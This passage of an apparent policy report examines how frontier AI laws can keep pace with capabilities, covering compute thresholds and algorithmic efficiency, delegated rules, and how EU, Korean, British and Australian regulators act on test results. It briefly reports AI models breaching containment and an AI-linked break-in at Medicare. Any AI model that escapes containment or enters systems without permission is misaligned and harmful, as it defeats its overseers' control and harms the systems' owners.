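| Developers will withhold products | Release dates by country before and after the EU began enforcement in August 2026 |
| The United States will retaliate | A tariff or trade threat that names a safety duty for frontier models |
| Voluntary promises fail when they become costly | Internal records of launches that followed bad test results |
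| Penalties come too late | Developers' assets and insurance compared with the damage their models could plausibly do |
| Citizens want new rules | Surveys that mention delays, prices and the law that already exists |

The release dates are probably the easiest evidence to collect, and a researcher could start now by comparing those in the EU with those in Britain and Australia. Only developers have the launch records, which makes them the hardest evidence to collect, so a government might need a law to obtain them and check whether voluntary promises work.

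Even with perfect data, people would still disagree on other questions, such as how large a sure loss a country should accept to reduce a small chance of catastrophe, and who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete. Under the Productivity Commission's approach, the public bears it until officials can show a gap in existing law, whereas a frontier statute requires developers to show that they are managing it.

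## How can the law be kept in step with changing capabilities?

If Australia passes a frontier statute in 2027, regulators will have to apply it to models that nobody has designed yet. Legislators can prepare by allowing parts of the law to be changed without a new act. The EU, South Korea and Australia already use most of the available methods, and each method gives up some certainty for companies or some control by parliament. A power to update the law also does little if nobody uses it. Experts and EU governments had been asking for an update to the EU's compute threshold, which the European Commission can change on its own initiative, but it had not done so by July 2026.

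### Changing the rules without a new act

A law needs the least updating when it states a duty as an outcome. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that safeguards are adequate if they reflect the state of the art. A filter that is adequate in 2026 may therefore be inadequate in 2028, even if the law stays the same. A frontier AI law could use the same approach to require developers to reliably stop their agents from entering computers without permission.

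The drawback is that the provider has to judge what is adequate and finds out it was wrong only when a regulator or court disagrees. A mistake could be expensive. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine for the Act's prohibited practices as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Legislators can instead leave technical detail to a ministry, as South Korea's AI Basic Act does through a presidential decree and ministerial notices. The ministry released its draft decree on 8 September 2025, and the president signed the final version on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. This took four and a half months, including a 40-day notice period reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The government revised the decree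 within another six months, but the changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern procurement, start-up funding and research institutes rather than frontier safety.

Outside standards bodies can be slower. The EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus, partly because technical standards came late. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which came six days before the original deadline. Legislators set fixed new dates instead of waiting for the standards. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but another delay would need another act.

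The EU's executive can change the compute threshold in the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for instance after algorithmic improvements. Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council of member states three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. South Korea's parliament made the list of high-impact AI areas in its Basic Act adjustable in a similar way. CSET's translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten areas and an eleventh category for any added by presidential decree.

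Codes of practice are harder to change than they seem. The European Commission says that its AI Office will review the code for general-purpose AI at least every two years, and that the code cannot add to the obligations in the EU AI Act. The first version took a year to write and involved more than 1,400 participants. Between reviews, the AI Office can issue guidance, which is much quicker.

A fixed review date makes officials look at a rule but does not make them change it. An expiry clause is stronger, because the rule ends if nobody acts. The European Commission's power to change the compute threshold runs for five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless the Parliament or Council objects, so it is unlikely to lapse by accident. Under Australia's Legislation Act, most rules made by ministers lapse after about ten years unless the government remakes them. Ten years is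 far too long for a compute threshold, but a statute could set a shorter period. The risk is that a useful safety duty lapses because parliament was busy with other work.

Finally, an incident or a capability finding can prompt a review. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Australia's rapid review after the Medicare break-in had no such legal trigger, so ministers could have chosen not to hold it. The government released the recommendations 47 days after the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the terms of reference.

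| Method | Who decides | Speed | Cost in certainty | Cost in parliamentary oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty stated as an outcome | The company, then a regulator or court | Immediate, as good practice improves | High until courts have decided some cases | Parliament sets the aim but not the detail |
| Delegated technical standards | Ministry or standards body | Months for a decree, often years for outside standards | Low once published | Moderate, less if parliament can reject them |
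| Adjustable threshold | Minister or Commission | Several months | Low today, but developers must plan for changes | Moderate, less with a veto |
| Code of practice | Regulator, with experts and companies | About a year to write; guidance is faster | Low for companies that follow it | High, since parliament does not vote on it |
| Fixed review date | Officials or a minister | On the date | Low | None, and it may prompt a debate |
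| Expiry clause | Parliament or a minister, by renewing the rule | On the date | High as the date approaches | None if parliament must renew it |
| Review after an incident or finding | Government or an expert panel | Weeks | Moderate, since nobody can predict it | Depends on who acts on the result |

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the amount needed after t years is

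C(t) = C(0) ÷ rᵗ

Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year. After two years it is

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would no longer cover a model with that capability. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover it for only about five more weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same rate to show that a training run that took 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

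Threefold is close to several older estimates. One of those collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In that estimate, the computation needed for a given performance fell about 2.7-fold a year, halving every 8.4 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

The latest general estimate is higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the fall at around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. This is the best guess of its author, Anson Ho, rather than the organisation's official figure. At tenfold, the requirement after two years is

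10²⁶ ÷ 10² = 10²⁴

| Fall per year | Basis | Operations needed after two years | Time until the requirement reaches 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | Older estimates | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years 1 month |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

At Ho's rate, the computation needed for a given capability would have fallen by more than half while South Korea was finalising its decree.

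The tenfold figure is too uncertain to write into a statute, though. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found individual reductions of between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and called its own method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher number partly by giving subjective weights to different levels of capability. Ho is also suspicious of the tenfold figure's implication that training became about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose designs are not all that different.

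Ho gives two explanations for such fast progress, with different implications for drafting. One is better training data, including the outputs of stronger models (distillation). DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the computation. If distillation explains much of the fall in required computation, legislators could partly fix the threshold by also counting the computation used for the stronger model. The other explanation is that some improvements work much better in very large training runs. In that case, the average overstates how quickly small developers are catching up, and fewer dangerous models will fall below the threshold.

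A fixed threshold also goes out of date by covering too many models. The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so more and more models pass any fixed number. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. Many of them will be nowhere near the frontier. Raising the threshold would reduce paperwork for their developers but exempt more small models that have caught up with last year's leaders, and lowering it would do the reverse, so no single number can fix both problems. A threshold that fell automatically every year would eventually cover university laboratories.

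The Commission's hesitation is therefore understandable, but it has lasted a long time. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief governments that September. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note then made the threshold review a priority for 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. This order seems wrong, since better criteria would make the threshold matter less.

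### Computation after training

A user can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computation, which lets it reason for longer or try many solutions and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but might require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more computation while it runs. The EU's threshold does not count that extra computation, and neither did the American reporting threshold that has since been revoked.

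This weakens the measure because a developer finishes training once, before release, whereas users choose how much computation to use on each task afterwards. In the British institute's hardest cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra used about $168 of computing in a typical successful run. A threshold based on training would not count any of it. Multiplying the two effects would probably count some gains twice, because estimates like Ho's probably include gains from models that already reason at length.

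*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many techniques for using extra computation reach a plateau, so a model at GPT-4's level could not make good use of 100,000 times more. Agents now work productively for hours, so the plateau is probably less of an obstacle than it was in early 2025. The paper suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold for most models and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. That would help for a while, but the lower threshold would also go out of date.

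*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes counting all the computation used to develop and run a model, with cloud companies tracking unusually large amounts. This would close more of the gap, but it would require cloud companies to learn more about what their customers are doing, and it would miss open-weight models run on people's own machines.

### Thresholds based on capability, size or spending

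A capability threshold does not weaken when training takes less computation. If a law covers any model that can take over a defended company network unaided, it covers such a model whether training took 10²⁶ operations or 10²³. But the test for that capability can become outdated as models improve. The British institute needed a harder network within months of a model beating the old one, so a statute should let the institute replace a test without changing the legal definition.

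*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds can identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests against capability thresholds can then show which of those models need stronger safeguards.

Company size is the easiest criterion to check because revenue is in the accounts, and inflation erodes a revenue threshold only slowly. California uses one for its strictest rules, and South Korea uses several to decide which foreign companies need a local representative. But revenue shows what a company can afford, not how dangerous its model is. A young laboratory could have a very capable model and no sales. Size is a reasonable basis for deciding how much paperwork to require, but not whether a model should be tested.

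Spending thresholds go out of date fastest because computing gets cheaper as well as more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in hardware at about 1.3-fold a year. Take a training run that costs $100 million, the minimum that New York's legislators at first proposed. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a run that produced the same capability two years later would cost

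$100 million ÷ (3 × 1.3)² ≈ $6.6 million

With a tenfold gain, the cost would be about $600,000. New York probably lost little by dropping its spending test.

### From a test result to a rule

The EU has the most complete process for turning evidence into action. The Commission appointed its scientific panel in June 2026, and the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after it gained the power, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. After recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, panel members contributed questions to the office's requests to both companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that these covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.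 If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can use its stronger powers over the models.

By late November, incidents had led to questions through this route. Changing a rule would take a further decision, such as amending the threshold or proposing a new law, and the Commission does not have to make one when the answers arrive.

South Korea's process is shorter. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the safety duty and also writes the notices that set the duty's criteria, so it could add a criterion based on a test result within months. The decision would be the ministry's, because the country's safety institute can only advise.

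In Britain, the AI Security Institute reports its findings to ministers, but they have no duty to respond, and no regulator of frontier developers exists to act on the results. The prime minister could legally have ignored the results of the December cyber test. The Cabinet Office plans for near-miss reporting might give a regulator a role, at least for essential services.

The Australian Government says information should pass from regulators to the AI Safety Institute and then to ministers, who are meant to use the institute's findings to keep the law up to date. Neither step has a deadline, and in September the institute heard about the Medicare break-in nine days after OpenAI's email. The proposed regulator could fill this gap if the Standards require it to publish a response to the institute's findings.

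Canada has no frontier AI regulator for its institute to inform, and no frontier AI statute that the institute's findings could be used to update. In Japan, Singapore and India, a test result can lead to new guidance, but only a minister or parliament can make that guidance binding, and neither is required to respond to the result.

Ansari draws lessons for monitoring AI in use from aviation safety reporting and from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval. Aviation also offers a remedy for the missing step. Canada's Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules. A minister who receives one of its recommendations has 90 days to tell the board what the government will do or to give written reasons for doing something else. If Britain had the same rule for its AI institute, ministers would have until 1 March 2027 to answer a recommendation based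 on the December test.

The comparison is limited because air accident investigators can collect the wreckage and the flight recorder, while most of the evidence about an AI agent is on its developer's servers. A duty to reply would therefore need to go with a duty on developers to keep records and hand them over.

### Discretion for ministers and developers

Powers to adjust a law can be used to weaken it as easily as to update it. South Korea's parliament passed a safety duty, but the ministry sets the criteria that determine whether any company falls under it. In the EU, two of the governments that wanted a higher threshold were thinking of their own companies. A Canadian minister with the same power would have an even clearer conflict of interest, because the government is buying shares in Cohere.

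Developers also get discretion. Ansari cites Carey's argument that the EU's reliance on "systemic risk" leaves private companies to define the most important risks. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three campaign groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. ITIF, by contrast, finds South Korea's law too burdensome and would replace its compute thresholds and reporting requirements with oversight of how systems perform. That would suit both developers and safety advocates if officials could measure performance well, but at the frontier they often can't without the developer's help.

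The usual reply is to limit the power rather than abolish it. A statute can state the reasons for which a minister may change a threshold, as Article 51 of the AI Act does. It can also give parliament a veto, as in Australia, where either house can disallow most ministerial rules. The amended AI Act lets the Commission exempt some high-risk products from duties that other EU laws already cover, but only if this does not reduce the overall level of protection, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A similar condition for frontier AI would let a minister replace an outdated test but not simply drop it.

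To make changes predictable, a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu recommends updating the EU's code on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. The open letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' own claims about computation and test results. That capacity is probably the most valuable safeguard, because a minister who cannot check a developer's claims will end up relying on them, whatever the statute says.

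A veto cannot make a minister act, and inaction has been the EU's problem with its threshold. Requiring the minister to publish reasons every year for keeping the threshold unchanged would at least make inaction visible. For urgent cases, a statute could let a minister bring a newly dangerous kind of model under the rules immediately, with the change lapsing after twelve months unless parliament confirms it. Exempting models could require a parliamentary vote first, so that a minister could not quietly exempt a favoured company. Developers would have to accept that some models would come under the rules suddenly.
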